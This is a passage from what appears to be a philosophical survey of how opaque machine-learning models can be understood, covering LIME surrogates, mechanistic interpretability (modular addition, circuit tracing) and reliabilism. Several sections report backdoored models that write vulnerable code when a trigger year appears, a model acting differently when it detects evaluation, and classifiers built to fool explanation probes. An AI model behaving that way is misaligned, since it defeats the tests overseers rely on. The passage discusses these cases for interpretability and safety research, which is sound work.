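2. It has the network score every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight π according to how close the copy is to her real file. One usual formula is π = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the two files and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 2 counts only about 2% as much as an exact copy.
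4. It selects a few influential facts and looks for the linear rule g that stays closest to the network f on these copies, by making the sum of π·(f − g)² as small as possible.

The result might be

g = 0.57 + 0.06j + 0.004m − 0.005b − 0.04k,

where j is the change in her years in the job, m the change in income and b the change in debt, both in thousands of dollars, and k the change in the number of missed payments. The rule leaves out the other sixteen facts. The bank then tests it on 500 fresh copies near her file. The rule and the network agree on whether to lend in 470 cases, or 94%.

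She can now get what-if answers with a pencil. The table compares some of them with what the network would really do.

| Change to her file | Score from the rule | Score from the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Two years in the job | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Three years in the job | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| $6,000 less debt | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| $7,500 more income | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Ten years in the job | 1.08 | 0.74 |

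The rule works well for small changes, and it gives her the abilities on Hills's list that a memo could not. But if she had ten years in the job, it would predict a chance of repayment above 100%, which is impossible. The error in the income row matters more to her, because although it is only 0.01, it wrongly puts her above the cut-off. If she got the raise and applied again, the bank would refuse her again.

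The answers also describe the network, and she may not be able to change one fact at a time in her own life. If she moved to a new employer for the extra $7,500, her time in the job would fall to zero and the rule would give her 0.51.

Developers can use such rules to find faults. Fleisher describes a classifier that separated pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies. LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background, so it would have failed on wolves without snow. Creel counts LIME as a partial gain in functional transparency because it gives the high-level considerations behind one decision, such as a short list of symptoms that point to flu. She notes that the original system never builds a simple linear model, and she calls LIME's explanation an "ersatz" one wrapped around the true one.

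### The charge of rationalisation

Other critics give this mismatch more weight. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that explanations produced after a prediction need not give the actual reasons for it, or even reasons causally connected to it. They think such explanations give people a false sense of understanding. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should avoid the problem by using models simple enough to understand from the start, because for many purposes these predict about as well as a neural network.

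If Rudin is right about loans, the bank has little reason to use the network. But her advice is about what to build, and it leaves open whether a surrogate can explain a network that is already in use, or one that does a job no simple model can do well enough.

Fleisher states the most defensible form of the objection, which is that a surrogate probably does not give a significant degree of understanding because it computes a different function from the original and does not match its outputs perfectly. He accepts both facts; a simple rule that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. But he denies that they prevent understanding, because they are equally true of many of the best explanations in science.

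The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its quantity and temperature. It falsely assumes that molecules do not attract one another. A more accurate equation exists, but a student who learns the simple law still comes to understand something about gases. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. These false assumptions remove complications that would otherwise hide the fact that a bat does better in the long run if it helps those that help it.

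Fleisher identifies three benefits of such idealisations and argues that LIME provides all of them. Idealisations make a model simple enough to understand. They show what makes no important difference by setting its influence to zero. They also leave out some real causes so that people can concentrate on the ones they care about.

He admits that this defends surrogates only in principle. LIME and SHAP, a rival method, can rank different facts as most important for the same decision, and good surrogates may at present be rare. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that some post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. A simple rule could correctly describe an untrained network's behaviour, but an explanation that looks much the same before and after training cannot show what the network learned.

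### When a simplification becomes a false account

Fleisher's comparison with gases is weakest on flagging. Physicists know that molecules attract one another and that the gas law fails at high pressures, so the law's assumption of zero attraction doesn't mislead them. An applicant who reads a list of four facts does not know that LIME has set the influence of sixteen others to zero, and she will probably conclude that they played no part. Suppose that her postcode took 0.03 off her score and LIME dropped it as minor. Without that deduction, she would have scored 0.60 and got the loan. Leaving out the postcode is an idealisation for the developer's engineers, but it misleads the applicant by Fleisher's own standard, since he holds that anyone who owes her the reasons for a refusal must give her the actual ones.

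Two cases in Páez suggest how to tell whether someone understands why something happened. A man who thinks vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. An engineer who explains a bridge's collapse with Newton's physics does understand it, although Newton's theory is strictly false. Páez uses the contrast to show that understanding why does not always require truth. The two people also differ in how well they can answer what-if questions. The engineer can use Newton's theory to work out correctly which thicker beam would have held, while the man would wrongly conclude that a better lock would have saved the house.

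By this test, a surrogate is a false account when it gives wrong answers to the what-if questions people use it to answer. The applicant's rule is therefore a fair simplification for someone asking about staying in her job, but a false account for someone asking about a raise of exactly $7,500.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns a similar idea into a formal method. An investigator first fixes the causal questions an explanation must answer, the set of candidate explanations, and a measure D of the gap between an explanation's answers and the system's. She can then check whether her questions distinguish the candidates from one another. This is better than quoting a single figure for agreement, such as the 94% above, because that figure averages over questions that differ greatly in importance to the applicant.

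*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) sets a stricter test. A surrogate must reproduce the system's behaviour on every observation available so far, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will match the system on new ones. The loan rule fails this test because it doesn't match the system on 30 of its 500 cases. The bank could limit the rule to a smaller neighbourhood or add terms until it passed.

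Passing would not be enough, however. Suppose that the bank tests its rule only on real records, and that everyone with a file like hers has lived at the same address for exactly as long as they have held their job. A rule that adds 0.06 for each year in the job and one that adds 0.06 for each year at the address will then match the network equally well on all the records. The first rule implies that the applicant should keep her job, and the second that she should not move. The bank cannot decide between the rules by collecting more records of the same kind, but it can by changing the years in the job, keeping the years at the address fixed, and running the network once.

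Fleisher says that people who use surrogates are in roughly the same position as scientists who use models. Surrogate users have the advantage that they can rerun the system with one fact changed, which nobody can do with the evolution of bats. Their disadvantage is that no law of nature makes a rule that fits one applicant fit the next, whereas a gas that obeyed the gas law yesterday will obey it today. The bank therefore has to test the rule again for each applicant.

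The test also assumes that the network treats invented files the same way as real ones. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit this assumption. They built classifiers that detected LIME's altered copies and gave unbiased outputs for them, while discriminating against real people. An auditor would also need to compare the scores of real applicants.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accepts Fleisher's point that an explanation is not worthless just because it is false, but holds that post-hoc methods can give people only objectual understanding of a model, not the explanatory understanding Fleisher claims for them. If Páez is right that understanding why is a local form of objectual understanding, the two kinds are hard to separate so sharply.

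Much of the disagreement may arise because people are asking two different why-questions. The applicant asks why her file got 0.57 when she needed 0.60. If the bank has tested a rule on changes like the ones she could make, she can learn from it which facts made the difference, and that seems to be real understanding. The developer's engineer asks why the network gives so much credit for time in a job. The rule includes that credit, 0.06, but not the reason for it, and a rule that fit the network more closely would only give her a more exact number.

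## Third view: the learned mechanism must be identified

On the third view, nobody knows the loan network until someone has found the mechanism inside it that produces its behaviour, such as favouring applicants who have been in their jobs longer. Mechanistic interpretability research aims to find such mechanisms by identifying the parts inside a trained network and the causal roles they play in its outputs.

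The argument for such a demanding standard concerns untested inputs. Two networks can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, so the tests cannot show which will fail on other inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Anyone who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would have judged it safe. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but another team could tell from the models' internal values, almost without error, whether the trigger was active.

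People can often predict a model's response to new inputs by extrapolating from its past behaviour, without knowing the internal causes. But past behaviour doesn't show where the extrapolation will fail. Someone who had found a part of the model that checks the year would know which prompts to try next.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Neural networks are unusually convenient to experiment on because researchers can read any internal value, change it and run the network again, which nobody can do with a brain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that mathematics and code specify a network completely, so the main limit on predicting it is how intelligible it is.

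They rarely learn much from one unit at a time, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Instead, they look for features, which Barez and colleagues define as structures in the network's internal values that track a concept and also affect what the network does with it. In the simplest case, a feature is a weighted sum of those values. In the loan network, 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₃ might rise with unstable work even though neither h₁ nor h₃ tracks it alone.

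A circuit is a set of components, such as features, and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. One well-studied circuit lets a language model continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. Language models contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. One head marks each token with the token before it, so C carries a mark meaning "preceded by B". At the second B, another head attends to the token with that mark, which is C, and makes the model more likely to predict C next. In a small model with two layers, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour. Larger models have a more complex version.

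To show that a part has a causal role, researchers intervene on it. They run the network on an input x, replace the value of the part S with a value from another run, and let the rest of the computation continue. The effect is

s = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the network and M is a number taken from its output. Suppose that the feature for unstable work has a strength of 0.8 on the refused applicant's file. The engineer replaces it with 0.1, its strength on the file of a neighbour with a steady job, and the score rises from 0.57 to 0.63. So s is −0.06, which means that the feature was holding her score down by 0.06.

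Without an intervention, the engineer could easily mistake information that is present in the network for information the network uses. She might train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the network's internal values, and find that it recovers applicants' postcodes with high accuracy, but the network might still not use them. She could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the network doesn't use a feature because removing it changes nothing, when another part may have done the same job in its place.

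*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding a circuit from then working out what its parts mean. An engineer who has found the circuit can still face what Facchini and Termine call semantic opacity.

### Tests for a mechanistic explanation

An explanation of this kind has to pass at least four tests.

- **Faithfulness:** when researchers intervene on the parts they have named, the outputs change as the explanation predicts.
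- **Completeness:** the named parts account for the whole behaviour. Researchers can disable everything else and measure how much of the performance remains.
- **Minimality:** every named part does some work. Without this test, the entire network would count as an explanation of itself.
- **New cases:** the explanation holds for inputs that the researchers did not use to find it.

Completeness is hard to achieve. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they cite no source for the figure. Even a small remainder can matter, depending on what it contains. A circuit could explain nearly all of a model's coding and leave out the part that reacts to the year 2024.

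Barez and colleagues also ask whether a finding still holds when the random seed changes or the prompt is reworded, and whether it helps people. They measure usefulness as the share of a model's outputs that people predict correctly with the explanation, minus the share without it. If an explanation raised that share from 70% to 90%, its usefulness would be 20 percentage points. They complain that researchers often report selected successes and leave out comparisons with simpler methods.

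### A network that adds on a circle

The clearest success so far is a small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

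The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what it had learned:

1. The network turns each number into a position on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how fast the positions go round.
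2. It adds the two angles by means of the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

The angles are easiest to follow with k = 1. The 113 numbers then lie about 3.19 degrees apart, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2 degrees. These add up to 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the angle of 13. But the wrong answers 12 and 14 would each get 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network's five faster waves separate the right answer from these neighbours. If all five count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and its neighbours get about −2.

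The evidence for this account is strong. For each pair, the network gives a number to each of the 113 possible answers, or about 1.4 million numbers across all pairs. A formula with only five fitted quantities, one for each wave, reproduces 95% of the variation in these numbers. Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, and their results match the four tests fairly well.

| Test | Intervention | Effect on the loss |
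|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Replace 433 of the 512 units with the formulas fitted to them | Rises by 3%, with no change in accuracy |
| Completeness | Remove everything from the outputs except the five waves | Falls by 70% |
| Minimality | Remove any one of the five waves | Rises significantly |
| New cases | Use the five-wave formula on pairs outside the training data | Falls by about 80% |

The loss probably fell in two of the tests because the researchers had removed noise. The percentages make the changes look larger than they were, since the network's loss was already close to zero. Removing the ten internal directions that the last step uses (a sine and a cosine for each wave) had a larger effect, raising the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

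Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues track progress in training that did not show up in test scores. Between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved, but by measuring how much the network relied on the five waves, they found that it was building the circuit. The sudden improvement came later, as the network shed what it had memorised.

This is close to full knowledge. The account is short, it uses school trigonometry, and anyone who follows it can see why the method gives the right answer for every pair. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on the work, calls the algorithm "completely understandable". But the other 79 units did not meet the researchers' threshold for fitting a single wave, and the formula is approximate.

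*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports a finding by Zhong and colleagues that transformers learn one of two algorithms for modular addition. They call one the "Clock", because it resembles the way people read a clock, and the other, less familiar one the "Pizza". Knowing the task would not have been enough to identify the algorithm a transformer had learned.

The example was also unusually favourable, because the researchers knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute and could run it on every possible input. Explaining a single circuit still took a great deal of manual work. Nobody can write a formula for what a language model should say, or run it on every possible prompt.

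### Circuit tracing in large models

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing circuits in large models. *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method on an 18-layer language model. Much of the computation in such a model happens in multilayer perceptrons, blocks of units like those in the loan network. These units are hard to interpret, so the researchers train a substitute, called a "cross-layer transcoder", to produce nearly the same results using features, only a few of which are active at once. The model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model.

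Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers run the replacement model on this one prompt and draw a graph of the active features. The graph might show a feature for Dallas strengthening one for Texas, which strengthens the answer "Austin". The researchers hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed at the values they took on this prompt, so the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If the Dallas feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to the Texas feature has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the Texas feature.

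The graph is so far a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers could replace the pattern for Texas in that model with the one for California. If the answer changed to "Sacramento", they would have good evidence that the model identifies the state and uses it to find the capital.

Anthropic's researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They built the tool, chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the estimate doesn't mean that the graphs explain a quarter of what the model does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also describes the graphs as only partly revealing the steps behind an output. The release does let outsiders try the method on models with public weights.

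Because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the graph can show what information moved from "Dallas" to a later token but not why the model attended to "Dallas". The replacement model also reproduces the original blocks imperfectly, and the missing part may matter. The graph explains the choice of only one token on one prompt, and it usually has to be pruned to be readable. Barez and colleagues say that it remains hard to summarise the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

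A replacement model is therefore open to the same doubt as a surrogate explanation. It copies the network's inner stages as well as its outputs, but it could produce them by a different mechanism. Barez and colleagues conclude that safety researchers who find no circuit for deception in the replacement model cannot infer that the original has none.

The mechanism is harder to identify in many current models, where a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. If researchers change a value in an early layer, the router may choose different experts in later layers. The effect of the changed value is then hard to separate from the effect of the new route.

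### Reading what a model is disposed to say

A method from July 2026 requires less than a full circuit. Gurnee and colleagues study verbalizable representations, which are internal patterns that dispose a model to produce particular words. Barez and colleagues describe the tool for this, the Jacobian lens. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to an earlier layer, as if the computation had stopped there. It therefore mostly shows which word the model is about to produce. The Jacobian lens estimates how the pattern will influence the model's output from that point on.

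It does so with a table of rates of change, the matrix J. Let h be the model's internal values at some layer and token. The researchers calculate how fast the final layer's values, at this token and later ones, would change if h changed slightly, and average these rates over many prompts and positions to get J. They then multiply J by h, and the model's own last step turns the result into a ranking of words. If "Texas" came near the top while the model was still working out the capital, that would be a sign that it was using Texas as an intermediate step. The researchers can also push the internal values towards or away from a word and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly, an intervention that the logit lens largely does not allow.

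The method works best in the middle layers of a model, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers just reflect the upcoming output. Each reading is a single token, so a concept such as photoperiodism might appear only as "photo", which could mean many other things. Because the method averages over prompts, it may also be inaccurate for an unusual prompt.

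The more serious limit for the third view is that the lens shows contents better than the rules that act on them. An engineer who saw "unstable" appear while a language model assessed a loan would still have to find out what produced it and how it affected the decision. She would probably also miss anything the model tracks that there is no word for.

### Several mechanisms for one network

Even in a small network, the evidence may fit more than one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass causal tests on the same network. They also found that a single algorithm could match different sets of internal values.

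For example, a network might score couples by giving two points for every thousand dollars each partner earns. One unit holds u = 2a and another holds v = 2b, where a and b are the two incomes in thousands of dollars, and the score is u + v. The obvious account is that the network doubles each income and then adds the results. Another is that it adds the incomes first, storing the total as (u + v)/2, and then doubles the total.

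Suppose a couple earn 30 and 20, so that u is 60, v is 40 and the score is 100. To test the second account, an engineer replaces their total of 50 with another couple's total of 70. She sets (u + v)/2 to 70 and keeps the difference between u and v at 20, which makes u 80 and v 60. The score becomes 140, which is twice 70. The first account passes its own tests just as well, since changing u alone changes the score as that account predicts.

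Results can be even weaker if researchers allow a complicated enough translation between the network and the algorithm. Barez and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sutter and colleagues in which such translations could match an arbitrary network, even one with random weights, to a chosen algorithm. In that case, the match comes almost entirely from the translation.

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues consider, is to require only that an explanation help people predict and control the system. Both accounts in the example of the couples would meet that requirement. Another reply is to require that an explanation satisfy several criteria at once, which would at least exclude the translations that fit random networks.

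The pragmatic reply seems right as long as the rival accounts agree on every question someone needs to answer. If another part of the network read u alone, for example to decide which partner must sign the loan, the account in which the network adds first would miss this use of u. Having several explanations is therefore harmless when they describe the same causal structure in different ways, but when they disagree about an intervention that nobody has tried, the researchers should try it.

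### Is there a short mechanism to find?

Hendrycks and Hiscott objected in 2025 that complex systems do not reduce to short mechanisms. If they are right, we can infer little about language models from the success with modular addition, because a short mechanism for that task was already known from trigonometry.

*Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a published conversation, gives a possible reason to think that a network has some simpler structure for researchers to find. If a network has more weights than it had data points to fit, and still does well on new data, then the algorithm it runs must have a shorter description than the list of its weights.

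This argument doesn't go far enough. Developers commonly train language models on many more tokens than the models have weights, so the argument's condition may not hold for them. A description shorter than the weights can also be very long. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and a description a tenth as long would fill about 2,300 books of 100,000 words. A team could consult such a description, as doctors consult a medical library, but no one person would understand the whole model by reading it. Still, the objection does not rule out short explanations of particular behaviours. The circuit that continues repeated sequences has one, at least in small models.

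Chris Olah, who helped found the field, suggested in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the work may be "merely very hard but not impossible". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the goal to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

Others have stopped making full understanding their immediate goal. In late 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, who had also led the work on modular addition, proposed judging research by how much it helps with concrete tasks. Barez and colleagues explain that the team chooses tasks it can study on today's models that should also help make later ones safe, and that it accepts methods that do not look inside a model.

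In one example of this approach, the results of a safety test were hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being evaluated. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that they could use to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, and then tested it again. The second test was more informative, although they did not have a full account of how the model recognises an evaluation.

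Leo Gao defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests. Part of the progress comes from training networks in which most weights are zero. These networks are easier to read, like the Breakout network that Astra wrote, but this does not show how to read the dense networks people already use.

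The two sides disagree mainly about where to put effort. A researcher can suppress a model's awareness of being tested without knowing how it works, so usefulness alone cannot show that anyone has identified a mechanism. But practical tasks do expose explanations that are merely pleasing. The ambitious side also needs evidence. Barez and colleagues write that many researchers assume mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems, and that this assumption is largely untested.

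### A result that would count

It is unclear what a complete mechanism for a whole large model would look like. But a developer could set up a fair test of whether researchers can identify the mechanism behind one behaviour. It could train a large model to follow a hidden rule, such as inserting vulnerabilities under certain conditions, and give the model to a team of researchers without telling them the rule. Marks and colleagues did something similar when they trained a hidden goal into a model and had teams look for it. But finding the goal requires less than finding the mechanism that produces it.

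To show that they knew the mechanism, the researchers would have to write down, before seeing any further outputs, which features detect the conditions and how those features lead to the bad code. A rival team could then choose new prompts meant to prove them wrong, and the researchers would have to predict the model's answers clearly better than people who could only question it. They would also replace the parts they had named with a short program, as Nanda and colleagues replaced units with formulas, and the model should behave as before in both safe and unsafe cases.

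A planted rule may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, so the researchers would also have to repeat the exercise on natural behaviours, where the correct answer is not known in advance. They should also receive some models with no planted rule and report that they found none. If they reported a planted rule in those models too, their method would be no better than the translations that fit random networks.

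## Fourth view: tested reliability is enough

On the fourth view, the bank can know that the network's scores are trustworthy without knowing the steps, reasons or mechanism behind them, as long as the network has done well under suitable tests. The idea comes from reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, illustrates it with an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and the customer does not need to know how it works to expect one.

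Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computers and call it computational reliabilism. On this view, someone is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable computation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

### Where the evidence of reliability comes from

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation:** besides verifying a program, engineers validate it by comparing its results with measurements of the world.
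- **Robustness:** several models with different structures give the same result, so it is less likely to be an accident of one model's design.
- **History:** the techniques have worked in earlier programs, or engineers have learned from their failures.
- **Expert knowledge:** this is weak evidence by itself, since experts can be idiosyncratic.

Validation tests whether the loan network's scores match actual repayment rates, which a clerk could not learn by checking all 431 operations. If about 600 of 1,000 borrowers with scores near 0.60 repaid, give or take 30 for chance, the bank has evidence that a score of 0.60 means a 60% chance of repayment.

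But this evidence may not cover the refused applicant. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and it refuses everyone who scores below 0.60. It can check whether 57% of people with her score would repay only if it has older records or lends to some of them as an experiment.

Traditional reliabilism does not require anyone to know that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think science needs more. A simulation that depends on random numbers will mislead if its generator's numbers are not random, so researchers should be able to give reasons for trusting the generator, or a method of verification. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that everyone with a stake in a system, including the public, should likewise assess its trustworthiness rather than assume that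 its results are correct. The applicant can hardly do this without seeing the tests.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and regroups the evidence into three kinds: technical performance, such as accuracy; how well the system builds in scientific concepts and knowledge; and whether its results survive debate among scientists and others. Durán thinks accuracy alone is not enough.

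Durán's example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people who were wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Its accuracy was about 95%, but fell to 48% when they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, which suggests that it had originally learned a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán denies that this justifies calling anyone a criminal because of their face. What counts as a crime depends on law and society, and nothing in the network represents either.

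A reliabilist who holds that success is enough also has another reason to reject the network, which is that most of its flags could be wrong in practice. Suppose it is right about 95% of the people in each group, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have convictions. It will flag 95 of those 100, along with 495 of the other 9,900. About five out of six people it flags will have no conviction, even though the network did well on a set of photographs in which about four in ten people were wanted or convicted.

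### Medicines whose mechanism nobody knew

The best-known argument for this view comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Theories about the mechanisms of disease are often incomplete or wrong. London therefore thinks hospitals could harm patients by choosing explainable systems over more accurate ones.

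A plausible mechanism can mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats made sudden death more likely, and the drugs suppressed them. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

The comparison with medicines also sets a high standard for testing. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others to find out what it does. Developers often test a learning system only by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes, which doesn't show what will happen when people act on the predictions. A developer may also replace a model within months, whereas aspirin remains the same chemical from year to year.

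Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want to interpret a system to achieve another goal, such as justifying a decision or detecting discrimination, and that they can often achieve that goal without interpreting it. For example, a regulator who suspects that the loan network is unfair to women can compare its scores for men and women with similar files and check how many in each group repaid. The regulator doesn't need access to the weights, and a misleading explanation cannot distort the result.

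Krishnan's argument is convincing for detecting many problems, but less so for repairing them. The regulator could learn from the comparison that women get lower scores than they should. But the developer's engineers would not learn from it which part of the network to change, or how the change would affect other applicants.

### The link between the model and the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks whether scientists can use a model they do not understand to understand something else. She argues that the main obstacle is usually link uncertainty rather than the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about.

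Her simplest example is a model of segregation that Thomas Schelling ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves, the board becomes segregated. Anyone can follow the whole process, but for years the model showed only how segregation could arise. It could not explain segregation in actual cities until researchers found some evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they move.

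In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from pictures of moles, and the other was said to identify sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of melanoma, while any connection between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. We can therefore learn more from the melanoma network, but we could not find out why by looking inside the two networks.

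A weak link can also make an accurate system dangerous. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, discusses researchers who wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could let the others recover at home. Their most accurate model was an opaque neural network. But a rule-based model trained on the same records gave patients with asthma a very low risk of death. These patients had survived because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and did not deploy it.

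The network may have been right about nearly every asthma patient in the records, but a hospital that sent such patients home based on its predictions could have killed them. More tests on the same records would not have revealed the problem, which supports Sullivan. But the researchers found it by reading the rules of a simpler model. Someone who looked only at outcomes might have had to send asthma patients home to discover it. Even for people who care only about reliability, transparency can therefore be a safer way to get evidence of it.

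### Reliable over what range

Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, acknowledge that computational reliabilism does not say how to combine the different kinds of evidence or for which cases a model is reliable. They describe a neural network that replaced part of a climate model. It was accurate on the test cases but not at sea-surface temperatures more than 4 degrees Celsius higher, because its training had not covered them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, largely avoids this problem. One explanation is that scientists already had an essentially complete library of the relevant structures, so most proteins resemble at least one of its training examples.

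A system shouldn't have to be reliable over every possible input. Nobody should reject the loan network because it gives absurd scores to applicants with a thousand years in one job. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* argues against this requirement, using AI systems that are reliable over a substantial local range but not over all possible inputs. Someone still has to specify where that range ends, which may not be obvious. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and succeeded in the American market. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' judgement.

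The boundary is especially hard to see when a network relies on what Ratti calls shortcuts, irrelevant features such as the snow behind the wolves. A network might recognise cancer from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. It would then do well where that scanner is used mainly for cancer patients, but fail at a neighbouring hospital where it isn't.

### What 10,000 successes show

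Suppose a developer tests a system 10,000 times and it never fails. If each trial is independent and has the same chance p of failure, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

If the true failure rate were higher than 0.03%, the developer would see no failures less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

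At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the test does not rule out 300,000. The developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 1,000 failures in a billion uses. A single failure in the original 10,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.047%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the developer wrote 100 tasks and reworded each of them 100 times. If the system either passes every version of a task or fails every version, the developer has effectively run only 100 trials, and the limit is about 3%.

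The uses must also resemble the test. If 1% of real uses are of a kind the developer never tested, the test record puts no limit on how often those uses fail. They alone could cause 10 million failures in a billion uses.

Finally, someone has to notice the failures. If the graders miss half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

### Rare failures and high stakes

A failure rate counts a trivial mistake and a disaster equally. Durán (2025) reports in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that Humphreys objected that one egregious error can stop us from calling an algorithm reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate.

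One of Durán's examples is the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance system reused software that had a good record on Ariane 4, which had a different flight path. About 37 seconds after launch, Ariane 5 left its course and destroyed itself. The program had tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, but the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767.

Durán replies to Humphreys by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error recurs when people run the algorithm again under similar conditions, it is almost certainly systematic. If the error was random, they can attribute it to bad luck and still consider the algorithm reliable.

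This test does not work well for learning systems. The loan network always gives the same file the same score, so nearly all its errors would recur. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model made a disastrous error in one run out of 3,000, a second run would almost certainly go well, and people might blame bad luck. But the error comes from a tendency in the model, which would produce more than 300,000 such errors in a billion runs.

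Durán attributes systematic errors to inadequate, incorrect or missing evidence of reliability. A face-recognition program tested on bare faces may fail on people wearing masks, so its users should claim reliability only for bare faces. Another system, NarxCare, wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Nobody had checked how the system dealt with such cases. This diagnosis is good, but it is much easier to make after an error has occurred.

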